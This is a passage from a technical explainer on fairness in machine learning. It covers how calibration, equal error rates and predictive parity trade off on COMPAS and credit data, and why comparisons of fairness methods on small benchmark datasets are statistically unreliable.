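For COMPAS, with D at 0.13 and γ at 0.05, this comes to 95 percent. But equal accuracy is an easy condition to add. If both groups have a false positive rate of 30 percent and a false negative rate of 40 percent, a 13-point difference in base rates makes their accuracy differ by only 1.3 points. The formula also includes pairs of error rates that no available model can reach.

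For precision, Bell and colleagues had a computer count the solutions on a grid of whole percentages. The count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. Solutions were most common when both base rates were near 50 percent. They concluded that a 5-point tolerance leaves many solutions when base rates differ by up to 10 points, and sometimes up to 20.

They then turned to five real datasets on subjects such as school exams, loans and diabetes, none of them among the four discussed here. For 32 combinations of outcome and protected attribute, they asked whether a list of people could satisfy all three constraints if 30 percent of those on it lacked the outcome. Only three combinations had no such list of any length. One was failure in a German language exam in Ukraine, where the rates were 27 percent for rural students and 9 percent for urban ones. Base rates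 differed more, by 21 points, between racial groups in an American dataset on travel times, but such lists still existed because those rates were closer to 50 percent.

The optimizer chose these lists using everyone's true outcome, which a model would not have, so they don't show that a model could produce such lists. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding such a model remains an open problem.

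Equal precision is also only half of predictive parity, and a much weaker condition than calibration. Using ProPublica's counts, suppose a court moved a random 35 percent of the Black defendants rated higher-risk to the low category. The racial gaps would be 5.7 points in false positive rates, 5.5 in false negative rates and 3.8 in precision, all within a 6-point tolerance. But among people rated low, 44 percent of Black defendants and 29 percent of white defendants would have a new arrest, a gap of 15 points, up from 6 before the change.

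Tolerance helps less if the score itself must be calibrated by group. When the score explains the same share s of the variance in both groups, the gaps in false positive and false negative error both equal

difference in base rates × (1 − s).

In COMPAS, the groups' base rates differ by 13 points and the score leaves 89 percent of the variance in rearrest unexplained, so each error-rate gap is about 13 × 0.89, or 12 points. To bring both gaps down to 5 points, the score would have to explain 62 percent of the variance. Base rates differ by only 4 points between the sexes in the balanced Law School file and between racial groups in the drug-consumption data. In those cases, even a score that gave everyone their group's base rate would keep both gaps under 5 points.

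### Calibrated scores with equal decisions

Reich and Vijaykumar avoid the conflict by requiring calibration of the score, but equal error rates only for the decisions that a known cutoff produces. The theorem still holds, but it concerns average scores, so it doesn't rule out this combination.

They prove that a set of decisions can come from calibrated scores with a cutoff c if, in each group, at least a fraction c of the people selected have the outcome and less than a fraction c of those not selected do. The simplest such score gives each person the outcome rate among people in their group who received the same decision. Whether any such decisions also have equal error rates depends on the base rates, the cutoff and how well the original score ranks people.

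A small version for COMPAS can be built from ProPublica's counts. Move a random 15 percent of the higher-rated Black defendants to low risk, and a random 19 percent of the low-rated white defendants to high risk. Then give each of the four resulting groups its own rearrest rate as a score:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Score if labeled low risk | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Score if labeled high risk | 0.63 | 0.51 |
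| No new arrest, but labeled high risk | 38% | 38% |
| New arrest, but labeled low risk | 38% | 38% |

Reich and Vijaykumar set the cutoff at a 54 percent chance of avoiding rearrest, which is a 46 percent risk of rearrest. Both low-risk scores are below that risk and both high-risk scores are above it. The scores are calibrated and the error rates are equal, but accuracy falls from 65 to 62 percent.

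Their actual method finds the error rates that minimize the decision-maker's loss, then changes the original scores as little as possible to produce them, again with some randomness. They report that on COMPAS it eliminated the racial gaps in error rates and kept the scores calibrated.

The same label now stands for different risks, so the decisions lack predictive parity. Average scores also differ among defendants without a new arrest, and in the small version they are 0.49 for Black defendants and 0.37 for white defendants. The result also depends on everyone using the intended cutoff. A judge who used a cutoff of 0.35 would detain every Black defendant but only the white defendants labeled high risk. Reich and Vijaykumar offer a variant that works for a range of cutoffs, but it is harder to satisfy and makes the scores less accurate.

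The approach loses less accuracy when the data is better. Its other application was predicting whether Americans would keep up with rent, mortgage and utility payments, using a survey with more than 1,800 features. With the unadjusted scores, a cautious lender would have approved 80 percent of creditworthy people with more education and 66 percent of those with less. With the adjusted scores, the lender would have approved 73 percent of both groups, and the Brier score rose only from 0.072 to 0.073. This test equalized one error rate and left the other unequal. Leaving out sensitive features instead gave approval rates of 60 and 52 percent and a Brier score of 0.077.

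### Choosing a compromise

*Beyond Incompatibility* proposes a method, FAIM, for partly satisfying each requirement. FAIM builds three new versions of each group's scores. One is calibrated, one aims to match the groups' scores among people without the outcome, and one aims to match them among people with it. The user chooses a weight for each version. FAIM then finds the distribution of scores closest to all three, given those weights, and moves each group's original scores to it.

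FAIM did well on synthetic credit data, where the original model overrated one group and underrated the other. With equal weights, accuracy rose from 85 to 88 percent, and the share of creditworthy people in the underrated group whom the model rejected fell from 99 to 45 percent. When a model's errors are this large, there is a lot of room to improve calibration and error rates together. Elzayn and Goldin's identity implies that when a score is already about as accurate as the data allow, adjusting it can do little more than shift the gaps.

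On COMPAS, FAIM barely changed the results. Only people with scores near the cutoff changed category, and everyone who scored 1 to 3 or 6 to 10 stayed in the same one. The researchers recommend abandoning the model because they see no point in turning "random guessing into fair random guessing".

Expecting at least 90 percent accuracy for people with a score of 1 or 10 is too harsh on COMPAS. That expectation treats the scores as probabilities in tenths, but they only rank defendants. An AUC of 0.69 is also clearly better than the 0.50 of random guessing.

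## Turning calibrated scores into yes-or-no decisions

Reich and Vijaykumar's adjusted COMPAS scores gave Black and white defendants equal error rates, but the same yes-or-no label corresponded to different risks in the two groups. Predictive parity requires a label to correspond to the same risk in every group. Group calibration guarantees this for the scores, but not for decisions based on them.

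### One cutoff, two meanings

Suppose groups A and B have 100 people each, and a score with four values is perfectly calibrated in both:

| Score | People in group A | People in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 10 |

A cutoff of 0.5 selects 50 people from each group. In group A, 32 + 6 = 38 of them have the outcome, or 76 percent. In group B, 8 + 24 = 32 of them do, or 64 percent. Among the people not selected, the rate is 24 percent in group A and 36 percent in group B. A "yes" is therefore stronger evidence of the outcome in group A than in group B, although each score corresponds to the same outcome rate in both groups.

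The difference comes from how each group's scores are spread above and below the cutoff. Most of the selected people in group A score 0.8, while most of those in group B score 0.6. Both groups have a base rate of 50 percent, so this problem is separate from the conflict between calibration and equal error rates.

Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, proved that for some calibrated scores, the only shared cutoff that equalizes the outcome rate among the selected is one that selects only people with the top score. In the example, selecting only people who score 0.8 gives an outcome rate of 80 percent in both groups, but the rates among everyone else are 30 and 47 percent. Separate cutoffs for each group can equalize one of the two rates, but not always both. Canetti and colleagues explain that turning a score into a decision discards information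 differently in each group. A person's group then becomes informative again, even though it added nothing to the score.

### Finding the best rule with predictive parity

Benger and Ligett solve the problem exactly for scores with a finite number of values. Their rule uses only a person's score and group, and it may include a lottery. For each group, let μ be the share selected, p the outcome rate among the selected and q the outcome rate among the rest. These must average to the base rate:

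base rate = μp + (1 − μ)q.

The first step is to find which pairs of p and q each group can have. For a given μ, the highest possible p comes from selecting people in order of their scores, with a lottery at the last score if there isn't room for everyone who has it. The same rule gives the lowest possible q, because the base rate is fixed. These are the pairs for ordinary cutoffs in the example:

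| Scores selected | Group A: p and q | Group B: p and q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 only | 80% and 30% | 80% and 47% |
| 0.6 and above | 76% and 24% | 64% and 36% |
| 0.4 and above | 70% and 20% | 53% and 20% |

On a graph of q against p, these pairs are the corners of the region's edge, and rules that use a lottery at a single score give the points on the edge between them. Less informative rules give the points inside the region. If a lottery with probability μ, instead of the rule, decides who is selected in a random part of the group, the share selected stays the same, but p and q both move in a straight line towards the base rate.

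Predictive parity requires p and q to be the same in both groups, so the second step is to find where the two groups' attainable regions overlap. For any value of p, the lowest q that both groups can attain is the higher of their two minimums.

The last step is to search for the most accurate pair. With μ now the share selected from both groups together,

accuracy = μp + (1 − μ)(1 − q).

For a fixed μ, accuracy rises with p, so the best pair must lie on the edge of the overlap. The edge has a limited number of pieces, each with its own formula. On each piece, the best point is either an endpoint or a solution of a quadratic equation, so the algorithm only has to check a short list of points. It can also minimize a loss that weights the two types of error differently, such as the five-to-one weighting in the German credit data.

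In the example, group A's region contains all of group B's, so the overlap is group B's region. Its most accurate point is group B's ordinary cutoff of 0.5, with rates of 64 and 36 percent. Group B's decisions therefore stay the same, but group A has to match group B's rates, which lowers group A's accuracy from 76 to 64 percent and overall accuracy from 70 to 64 percent.

### Why one group may need a lottery

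No cutoff can give group A both a p of 64 percent and a q of 36 percent. A cutoff low enough to bring p down to 64 percent leaves q at 20 percent, and one high enough to bring q up to 36 percent leaves p at 80 percent. The rule has to be less informative than a cutoff. One solution is to apply the cutoff of 0.5 to a random 54 percent of group A and flip a coin for the others. People above the cutoff then have a 77 percent chance of being selected, and people below it a 23 percent chance.

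Every point on the edge of the overlap is on the edge of at least one group's region, but it is typically inside the other group's region, and a cutoff cannot produce points there. Benger and Ligett give an example in which no point on the edge of the overlap comes from a simple cutoff for either group.

The regions may also not overlap at all, which becomes more likely as the number of groups grows. The outcome rate among the selected has to exceed every group's base rate. On the large Law School file, a rule that predicts passing with predictive parity would therefore have to select Black examinees so strictly that the pass rate among those selected exceeds 96.7 percent, the rate recorded for all white examinees.

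Selecting everyone in one group and nobody in the other trivially satisfies the underlying independence condition, because the groups then have no decision in common for which to compare outcomes. This is clearly unfair, so readers need to consider the share of each group selected as well as the outcome rates.

### What parity changes on real data

Benger and Ligett tested the method on COMPAS, on American credit scores from FICO and on census data:

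| Data and groups | Ordinary cutoff | Most accurate rule with parity | Parity rule closest to equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, Black and white defendants | 66.29% | 65.63% | 65.26% |
| FICO, Black and white borrowers | 88.19% | 86.76% | 86.59% |
| California census income, men and women | 81.90% | 81.67% | Not reported |

The losses in accuracy are small. On COMPAS, the most accurate parity rule makes about 35 more mistakes among 5,278 defendants. But accuracy says little about who receives which decision. The published rates and accuracies are enough to calculate how often each COMPAS rule labels people high risk:

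| | Ordinary cutoff | Most accurate with parity | Closest to equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest, if labeled high risk | Black 68%, white 66% | 64% for both | 68% for both |
| New arrest, if labeled low risk | Black 36%, white 33% | 33% for both | 36% for both |
| Black defendants labeled high risk | 47% | 58% | 47% |
| White defendants labeled high risk | 24% | 23% | 14% |
| False positive rate, Black defendants | 31% | 42% | 31% |
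| False positive rate, white defendants | 13% | 14% | 7% |

The ordinary cutoff labels everyone with a score of 6 or more as high risk. The most accurate parity rule lowers the cutoff to 5 for Black defendants, which puts about 320 more of them in the high-risk category. Accuracy barely changes because just under half of the people with a score of 5 are rearrested. For white defendants, the nearest simple cutoff is still 6, but the rule has to label some of them at random. One version would do this for about 7 percent of them, or 150 people.

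Among rules with predictive parity, the one closest to equalized odds leaves every Black defendant's label unchanged and gives fewer white defendants a high-risk label. Benger and Ligett measure distance from equalized odds by how far each race's rate of high-risk labels differs from the overall rate, among people with the same outcome. The average difference is 0.146 for the closest parity rule, compared with about 0.150 for the most accurate parity rule and 0.098 for the ordinary cutoff. Predictive parity therefore increased the racial gap in errors that ProPublica had criticized.

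The effect on the FICO data is larger. With the ordinary cutoff, 91 percent of selected white borrowers and 79 percent of selected Black borrowers repay. The parity rule raises the repayment rate among selected Black borrowers to 91 percent by selecting far fewer of them. The published figures imply that it selects about 15 percent of Black borrowers instead of 32 percent, while the share for white borrowers falls only from 79 to 77 percent. Accuracy drops by just 1.4 percentage points, even though the rule roughly halves approvals for Black borrowers.

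The COMPAS figures depend on the assumption that the scores are calibrated. Benger and Ligett imposed this by pooling the races and giving each score the combined rearrest rate. This implies average scores of 51.3 percent for Black defendants and 40.6 percent for white defendants, while the recorded rearrest rates are 52.3 and 39.1 percent. On the recorded outcomes, a high-risk label would therefore probably still mean a somewhat higher risk for Black defendants than for white defendants. Removing the surplus recidivists makes pooling harder to justify, because it widens the racial gap in rearrest rates among people with a higher-risk rating.

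The census experiment avoids this problem by calibrating a logistic regression separately for men and women. Over 100 random splits, the average gap between the sexes fell from 3.6 to 0.5 percentage points among those selected and from 3.3 to 0.4 points among the rest. The remaining gaps come from errors in calibration. Benger and Ligett prove that if no score is off by more than ε, each gap is at most 2ε, and in their simulations the gaps were usually well below that limit.

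That guarantee is of little use for the smallest groups. In the German credit test set, the smaller group's standard error is 11 points. Calibration errors that large would allow gaps of 22 points, so the data there can't support a guarantee of exact parity.

### Earlier approaches

Canetti and colleagues reached predictive parity by setting two cutoffs for each group and deferring people who score between them to another decision-maker. On COMPAS, this approximately equalized both outcome rates while deferring fewer than 20 percent of defendants.

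They also equalized the error rates by deferring people at selected scores until the remaining Black and white defendants had the same distribution of scores. Any shared cutoff then gives both groups the same values on all four measures. They had to defer about 36 percent of all defendants when deferring only Black defendants, and about 25 percent when deferring only white defendants. The second option defers two-thirds of the white defendants. Most of the deferred defendants had very high or very low scores, where the algorithm was most confident.

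These equalities cover only the people who received a decision. The impossibility results still apply to the whole process, including what happens to the people whose decisions were deferred. Deferral can also harm those people, since a defendant may stay in jail while waiting for another hearing. The approach makes most sense if the second decision-maker is much more accurate, which might be true of a further medical test but may not be true of a judge deciding on bail.

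*Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022) achieves parity without abstaining, but it assumes very large groups with scores everywhere between 0 and 1, whereas COMPAS has only ten scores. The paper also proves that under full predictive parity, in every group but one, the optimal rule must select some lower-scoring people over higher-scoring ones.

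Equalizing only the outcome rate among the selected is easier, but it can produce stranger rules. In one simulation by Baumann and colleagues, a bank gained 7 from a repaid loan and lost 3 on a default, and one group was a tenth the size of the other but had a higher repayment rate. The most profitable rule that equalized the rates rejected the smaller group's best borrowers. This lowered the repayment rate among that group's approved borrowers to match the larger group's, so the bank could keep lending to more people in the larger group.

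Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*, identified a condition that rules this out. If, under the ordinary cutoff, every group's outcome rate among the selected is at least as high as the highest group base rate, the best rule is a separate cutoff for each group. Otherwise, their algorithm stops and recommends a different fairness measure. COMPAS easily meets the condition, with outcome rates of 66 and 68 percent among the selected and a highest base rate of 52 percent. The large Law School file, grouped by race, almost certainly does not, because a cutoff of 0.5 selects nearly all Black examinees, whose pass rate is far below the 96.7 percent for white examinees.

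In their COMPAS experiment, Zeng and colleagues reduced the gap between white and non-white defendants with almost no change in accuracy. They report a p-value of about 3 in 100 million from 100 repetitions, but the repetitions all resample the same defendants, so they are not independent evidence. The method also leaves unequal outcome rates among people labeled low risk.

### Objections to separate cutoffs and lotteries

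Canetti and colleagues object that parity can be harsher on a disadvantaged group. If one group generally has higher scores for a favorable outcome, such as repaying a loan, its selected members will have a higher success rate at a shared cutoff. To equalize the rates, a lender has to raise the cutoff for the lower-scoring group. The FICO result shows this clearly, and the two-cutoff rule on COMPAS was also stricter for Black defendants. A defender of parity can reply that the shared cutoff gave loans to Black borrowers who were more likely to default, and that default harms borrowers too. This is a reason to examine the cutoff, but it hardly justifies refusing half of the Black borrowers whom the lender would otherwise have accepted.

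A different concern with lotteries is that someone may be detained while a higher-risk person of the same race goes free, and neither can be given a reason that refers to their case. In the worked example, people with higher scores still have a better chance of selection, and people with equal scores have equal chances. Such a lottery may be acceptable for allocating a scarce benefit, where lotteries are a familiar way to choose among similar candidates. It is much harder to justify for jail, because its purpose is to make the label less informative for one group.

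As with Pleiss and colleagues' method, the loss brings no direct benefit to the other group. Parity protects against a user trusting the same label more for one group than for another. That protection is less necessary if the user can see the underlying calibrated score, since equal scores already mean equal risks.

All these rules raise a legal problem because they treat people with the same score differently based on their group. U.S. courts apply their strictest review when a government classifies people by race. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race or sex, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits different cutoffs by race or sex on employment tests. A court would have great difficulty defending its use of a COMPAS cutoff of 5 for Black defendants and about 6 for white defendants.

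One argument for group-specific cutoffs is that a shared cutoff is not neutral either, because its labels mean different things in each group. Another is that calibrating scores separately for each group already uses the protected attribute. Both are reasonable arguments about fairness, but neither makes group-specific cutoffs lawful, and the second could equally be used against group-specific calibration.

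*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) shows that separate cutoffs are optimal for two other fairness measures, demographic parity and equal error rates. It also derives rules for cases where the protected attribute is unavailable at the time of the decision. Benger and Ligett's algorithm requires each person's group as an input, so on COMPAS it is more useful for measuring how much predictive parity reduces accuracy than as a rule for a court to adopt.

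## Comparing fairness methods on these datasets

Researchers who propose a fairness method usually test it against earlier ones on a few of these datasets and report which did best. The ranking depends on which people fall into the test set, how the researchers prepared the data and which model each method started from. On datasets this small, any of these factors can put one method ahead of another that is just as good.

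### How large a gap chance can produce

Suppose two methods are equally accurate on German credit, and a researcher compares them on the same 300 borrowers. They make the same prediction for 255 people, so only the other 45 matter. On each of those, exactly one method is right, and since neither is better, the results behave like 45 coin tosses. The lead of one method over the other has a standard deviation of √45, or 6.7 borrowers, which is 2.2 percentage points of accuracy. More generally,

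standard error of the accuracy gap = √(share of people on whom the methods disagree / people in the test set).

A gap of up to 4.4 points is within the usual 95 percent range, and a gap of 3 points or more occurs about 23 percent of the time. Among ten equally good methods that disagree this often, the best and worst would differ by nearly five points on average.

The table assumes that the methods disagree on 15 percent of people. ACSIncome is a census-based dataset, included for scale.

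| Test set | People | Accuracy gap that chance can explain |
|---|---|---|
| German credit, one-eighth | 125 | 6.8 points |
| Law School, balanced file, one-eighth | 228 | 5.0 points |
| Drug consumption, one-eighth | 236 | 4.9 points |
| German credit, 30 percent | 300 | 4.4 points |
| COMPAS, one-eighth of the 5,278-person file | 660 | 3.0 points |
| COMPAS, one-third of the 6,172-person file | 2,057 | 1.7 points |
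| ACSIncome, one-fifth | 320,000 | 0.1 points |

These limits apply when both methods are tested on the same people. A researcher who copies a competitor's accuracy from an earlier paper is comparing results from two different test sets. If each set has 300 borrowers and accuracy is about 75 percent, chance can explain a gap of about 7 percentage points.

Fairness measures are even noisier. If a group makes up 15 percent of the borrowers and 40 percent of its loans are bad, a test set of 300 loans contains 18 bad loans from that group. Changing one of those 18 decisions moves the group's false positive rate by 5.6 points. When false positive rates are near 50 percent, the measured gap between that group and everyone else has a standard error of about 13 points.

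### Results across splits and retrained models

In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) tested four fairness methods, some in several variants, and four ordinary classifiers on five datasets, including German credit and two versions of COMPAS, one limited to violent rearrest. Every algorithm used the same prepared data and the same ten random splits, with two-thirds of the people in the training set. No method was both fairer and more accurate than the others on every dataset, and a single method's results varied greatly from one split to the next.

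One recommendation is to report results over a moderate number of random splits, but the test sets in these splits overlap. If ten test sets of 333 borrowers are drawn from the same 1,000 people, each person appears in about three of them on average. Dividing the standard deviation across splits by √10, as one would for independent samples, therefore makes the average look more precise than it is.

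The predictions for individuals can be just as unstable. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 100 logistic regressions on random resamples of the same COMPAS training set. All 100 agreed about one defendant in the test set and split evenly on another. To measure this, they define self-consistency as the chance that two of the models agree about a person. If B₀ of B models predict no rearrest and B₁ predict rearrest,

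self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / [B(B − 1)].

If 100 models split 80–20 on a prediction, its self-consistency is 0.68, and an even split gives about 0.5. With random forests, about half of the COMPAS test defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter had one close to 0.5. Retraining the model could easily reverse the predictions for the defendants near 0.5. Two fairness methods can therefore disagree about many defendants simply because of variation between training runs.

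Cooper and colleagues also measured how errors by group varied over ten splits. The figures are percentages, averaged over many models, with the standard deviation across splits:

| Data and model | Measure | First group | Second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | False positives | Not white, 14.7 ± 1.3 | White, 12.6 ± 1.3 | 2.1 ± 1.8 |
| German credit, random forest | All errors | "Women", 25.8 ± 5.1 | "Men", 28.1 ± 2.0 | 2.3 ± 3.1 |
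| Texas mortgages, random forest | All errors | Hispanic or Latino, 17.3 ± 0.1 | Others, 14.0 ± 0.1 | 3.3 ± 0.0 |

On German credit, the gap is smaller than its standard deviation, and the sex variable is also doubtful. A gap of similar size varies little in the Texas file, which has 576,978 mortgage applications.

Cooper and colleagues conclude from results like these that most fairness benchmarks are close to fair before anyone applies a fairness method. That conclusion is too strong for COMPAS. Their tables must count each kind of mistake as a share of everyone in the group, which makes the false positive and false negative rates lower than under the usual definitions. In their German credit results, women have a false positive rate of 13.8 percent, a false negative rate of 11.9 percent and a total error rate of 25.8 percent, roughly the sum of the two. Under the usual definitions, a group's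 total error rate is a weighted average of the other two rates, so it cannot exceed both.

About 52 percent of non-white defendants and 61 percent of white defendants had no new arrest. If the COMPAS figures follow the same pattern and 1 stands for a new arrest, dividing the COMPAS figures by those shares gives false positive rates of about 28 percent for non-white defendants and 21 percent for white defendants. The gap is then nearly 8 points instead of 2.

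One remedy for unstable predictions is to train 101 models and abstain unless at least 87 of them agree, the number needed to reach a self-consistency of 0.75. With random forests on COMPAS, this would leave almost half of the defendants without a prediction. On German credit, error rates were equal for the women and men who received predictions. But the procedure predicted a good loan for 99.9 percent of those women and 98.0 percent of those men, which left little room to treat the two groups differently.

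### Choices that papers do not explain

Readers often cannot tell what a researcher did with the data. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) examined 280 uses of 36 tabular datasets in 142 publications. For 16 percent of the 262 uses that involved prediction, the publication gave too little information to identify the outcome. For half of the 262, it did not fully specify the inputs, though in some of these cases a reader who knew the dataset could make a reasonable guess. Source code was available for only 39 percent of the 280 uses.

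COMPAS appeared in 69 of the publications, and 59 explained how they handled race. Those 59 used eight different approaches:

- 38 dropped some racial groups.
- 20 merged groups.
- One kept all six categories.

Of the 59 papers using COMPAS, 53 were left with only two racial groups. One paper kept every group, and none of the others treated Asian or Native American defendants as a separate group. A method that works only with two groups therefore looks more widely useful than it is.

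The way a study groups people by a protected attribute can skew a comparison of fairness methods, even when the choice is documented. Friedler and colleagues split German borrowers at age 25 because an earlier analysis had found the most discrimination at that cutoff. Choosing the cutoff this way can overstate discrimination, because chance may account for part of the largest gap in a sample of 1,000 people. In another of their tests, several versions of one method were consistently more accurate when the protected attribute had two values than when it had more.

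To see how much such choices matter, Simson and colleagues used Bank Marketing, a Portuguese dataset recording which customers accepted a savings offer by telephone. Nine papers had prepared it in seven ways. The versions differed in which file they used, whether they treated age, job or marital status as the protected attribute, and how they grouped people by age. The researchers trained 13 models on each version, averaged the results over ten splits and ranked the models.

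Rankings by F1 score, a measure of predictive performance, had an average correlation of 0.75 between versions. For rankings by equalized odds, the correlation was 0.04, so the fairest models on one version could not be used to predict the fairest on another with much accuracy. The methods that Friedler and colleagues had tested were similarly unstable.

The F1 and fairness rankings are not fully comparable. F1 ignores group membership, whereas equalized odds depends on which groups are compared, so a model could reasonably do well by age and badly by marital status. The models also differed less in equalized odds than in F1, with average spreads of 0.10 and 0.20, so noise could reorder the fairness rankings more easily. Either way, "the fairest model on Bank Marketing" is meaningless unless the author names the version and the groups.

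### Comparing methods from the same starting point

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, examined a long-standing claim that newer methods beat post-processing that sets a separate cutoff for each group. They left out COMPAS because of measurement bias and label leakage, and German credit because it is small and old and nobody can recover the borrowers' sex.

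They identify two errors behind many of the claimed improvements. Researchers often start the competing methods from different underlying models, so a method can win because its scores were better to begin with. They also tend to apply post-processing until error rates are exactly equal, while the newer method leaves a gap and keeps some accuracy in return. An invented example shows how the two errors combine:

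| | Accuracy | Largest gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model A | 80% | 15 points |
| Model A, group cutoffs for exact equality | 76% | 0 points |
| New fairness method B | 78% | 4 points |
| B's scores, cutoffs chosen for accuracy alone | 82% | 16 points |
| B's scores, group cutoffs allowing a 4-point gap | 79% | 4 points |

If a paper reported only the second and third rows, method B would appear to produce a two-point gain. The fourth row shows that the gain arises because B had better scores than A. In the last row, plain cutoffs applied to B's scores with the same permitted gap do better than B.

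Cruz and Hardt call the step in the fourth row unprocessing. It discards a method's fairness constraint and chooses the cutoffs that make the method's scores most accurate. To find the best cutoffs for a given gap in error rates between groups, they solve a linear program. Each group's pair of error rates must be attainable from its scores, and no two groups' rates may differ by more than the gap. Making the rates exactly equal can require random decisions for some groups, but allowing a small gap may make them unnecessary.

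They used five prediction tasks from an American census survey, each with 0.6 to 2.3 million people, and compared four racial groups. For each task they trained 1,000 models, with 50 random settings for each of 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. They unprocessed all the models on validation data, then applied group cutoffs to the most accurate one. On the test data, the resulting model was at least as accurate as every other model at every level of unfairness, within 95 percent confidence intervals.

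In three of the five tasks, a model trained with a fairness method produced the most accurate scores, so such training can be useful for improving them. Longer training may explain some of the advantage, since one of the stronger methods took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model.

The finding may not hold for the small datasets. Theory supports using group cutoffs when the scores are close to the best possible, which is easier to achieve with a million rows than with 1,000. Results on the study's smallest dataset, a health survey of about 49,000 people, also matched the main finding but had the widest confidence intervals. The study measured only error rates, so it does not rank methods by group calibration.

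### Changing the collection of datasets

In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) assembled FairGround, a collection of 44 tabular datasets with standard preparation code. They combined each dataset with different protected attributes to get 136 test cases. They ran seven fairness methods and an ordinary logistic regression on every case with five random seeds, each with its own split, for a total of 5,440 models.

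No method was consistently best. Many changes from the ordinary model were at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the fairness method had almost no effect. The researchers also tried to predict each method's effect from the dataset's properties. How well the other inputs predict the protected attribute mattered for all seven methods. Differences in base rates were critical for some methods but negligible for others, so switching from Law School by sex to Law School by race could change which method performs best.

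On Adult, COMPAS and German credit, three of the seven methods never came first on either fairness measure. Across all 44 datasets, each of the seven did best on equalized odds at least once. A researcher who tested only the usual three datasets could have dismissed methods that do best on others. However, a method has many more chances to come first by luck on 44 datasets than on three, so the comparison exaggerates how unrepresentative the three are.

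One of the three was the only post-processing method, which seems to contradict Cruz and Hardt. The main text describes it as the group-specific cutoffs of Hardt and colleagues, but a supplementary table labels it "CalibratedEqOdds", AIF360's name for Pleiss and colleagues' method, which cannot equalize both error rates. If the label is right, the result is weak evidence about group-specific cutoffs. The study also did not compare the methods at the same permitted gap.

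Several of the 44 datasets are versions of the same source, including four of German credit, three of COMPAS and two of Law School. For researchers who cannot run everything, Simson and colleagues select smaller collections by repeatedly adding the case whose results correlate least with those already chosen. Their main list of 22 cases includes three from German credit, three from COMPAS and one from Law School, but none from the drug survey. The five-case version includes none from any of these four sources.

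Low correlation is a questionable criterion for selecting small datasets. Results that are mostly noise correlate with nothing, so the procedure may select a dataset because its results are noisy. The second dataset it picked was a heart-disease dataset with 303 patients. The procedure also doesn't account for wrong labels or badly drawn samples.

### Why researchers still use the small files

Researchers still use these datasets despite the criticism. Benger and Ligett (2026) and *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) report results on COMPAS. Elzayn and Goldin (2026) report results on COMPAS and German credit, and *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) reports results on the drug survey. Simson, Fabris and Kern checked papers from 2023 and found that data practices had largely stayed the same, apart from the rapid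 adoption of the census tasks.

One reasonable argument for small benchmarks is that they run quickly. Cooper and colleagues' random forests took 35 minutes on German credit and 5 hours 40 minutes on 244,107 New York mortgage applications, although the second figure covers three protected attributes instead of one. Shorter runs save a lot of time for a researcher who is still fixing bugs and will run the code dozens of times.

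The datasets are also familiar. Many readers know roughly what accuracy to expect on COMPAS, so a figure of 90 percent would immediately suggest data leakage. Small datasets also make practical failures quick to find. In the FairGround experiments, one method sometimes failed to converge or gave everyone the same label, and a test on 1,000 rows can reveal such problems in a minute.

These arguments justify using these datasets to show that a method runs and behaves as its theory predicts, but not to rank methods whose accuracies differ by two points. Elzayn and Goldin's test of their mathematical identity on German credit is a good example of the first use.

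### Larger replacements and their limits

Census and mortgage data solve the problem of size, but they have faults of their own:

| Dataset | Rows | Outcome | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome, American census survey | 1.66 million | Income above a threshold | Nobody makes a decision from this prediction |
| Texas mortgage applications, 2017 | 576,978 | Whether the lender granted the loan | Shows the lender's decision, not repayment |
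| Dutch census | 60,420 | Whether a person has a high-status job | Not tied to any real decision |
| American health survey, MEPS | About 49,000 | At least ten medical visits in a year | Use of care can differ from need |
| Portuguese school students | 649 | Final grade | Smaller than German credit |

The mortgage data is the closest substitute for German credit, and Cooper and colleagues released software that makes it easier to use. However, its outcome is the lender's decision, whereas German credit records whether people repaid. This is a serious drawback for work on calibration, because if lenders refused qualified applicants from one group, a score calibrated to their decisions would reproduce those refusals.

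ACSIncome is a larger, more recent version of Adult and has the same artificial task. Some of the other census tasks are so easy with two groups that a test on them could hardly distinguish a good fairness method from a useless one. When Cruz and Hardt compared only white and Black respondents, the most accurate models for predicting employment and changes of address had gaps in error rates below one percentage point without any fairness method.

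European data would reduce the dependence on American race categories and institutions, but nearly 60 percent of the FairGround datasets come from the United States. The European ones include the Dutch census, several versions of the Portuguese bank and school data, and German credit. None of the replacements in the table concerns criminal justice, so they can't be used to study rearrest.

More rows reduce chance error but do not correct wrong labels. A comparison that uses both the census data, for precision, and COMPAS, for its connection to real decisions, is stronger than one that uses either alone, provided the author reports the two sets of results separately rather than averaging them into one ranking.

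### A checklist for running or judging a comparison

- Name the file, the number of people in each group, the outcome, the inputs and the groups, and publish the code that prepares them.
- Fix those choices before training, or report the results for every version tried.
- Give each method the same splits and a similar number of settings to try, and choose among them on validation data.
- Include an ordinary model, a constant prediction and group-specific cutoffs as baselines.
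- Compare methods at the same permitted gap in error rates, and check whether the apparent winner merely started from better scores.
- For each accuracy gap, state on how many test people the methods disagree, and give an interval for the difference.
- State the denominator of every error rate and how many people it contains.
- Measure calibration within each group separately, since a ranking by equalized odds does not cover it.
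- Repeat the comparison on at least one large dataset from a different source, and count several versions of one file as a single source.
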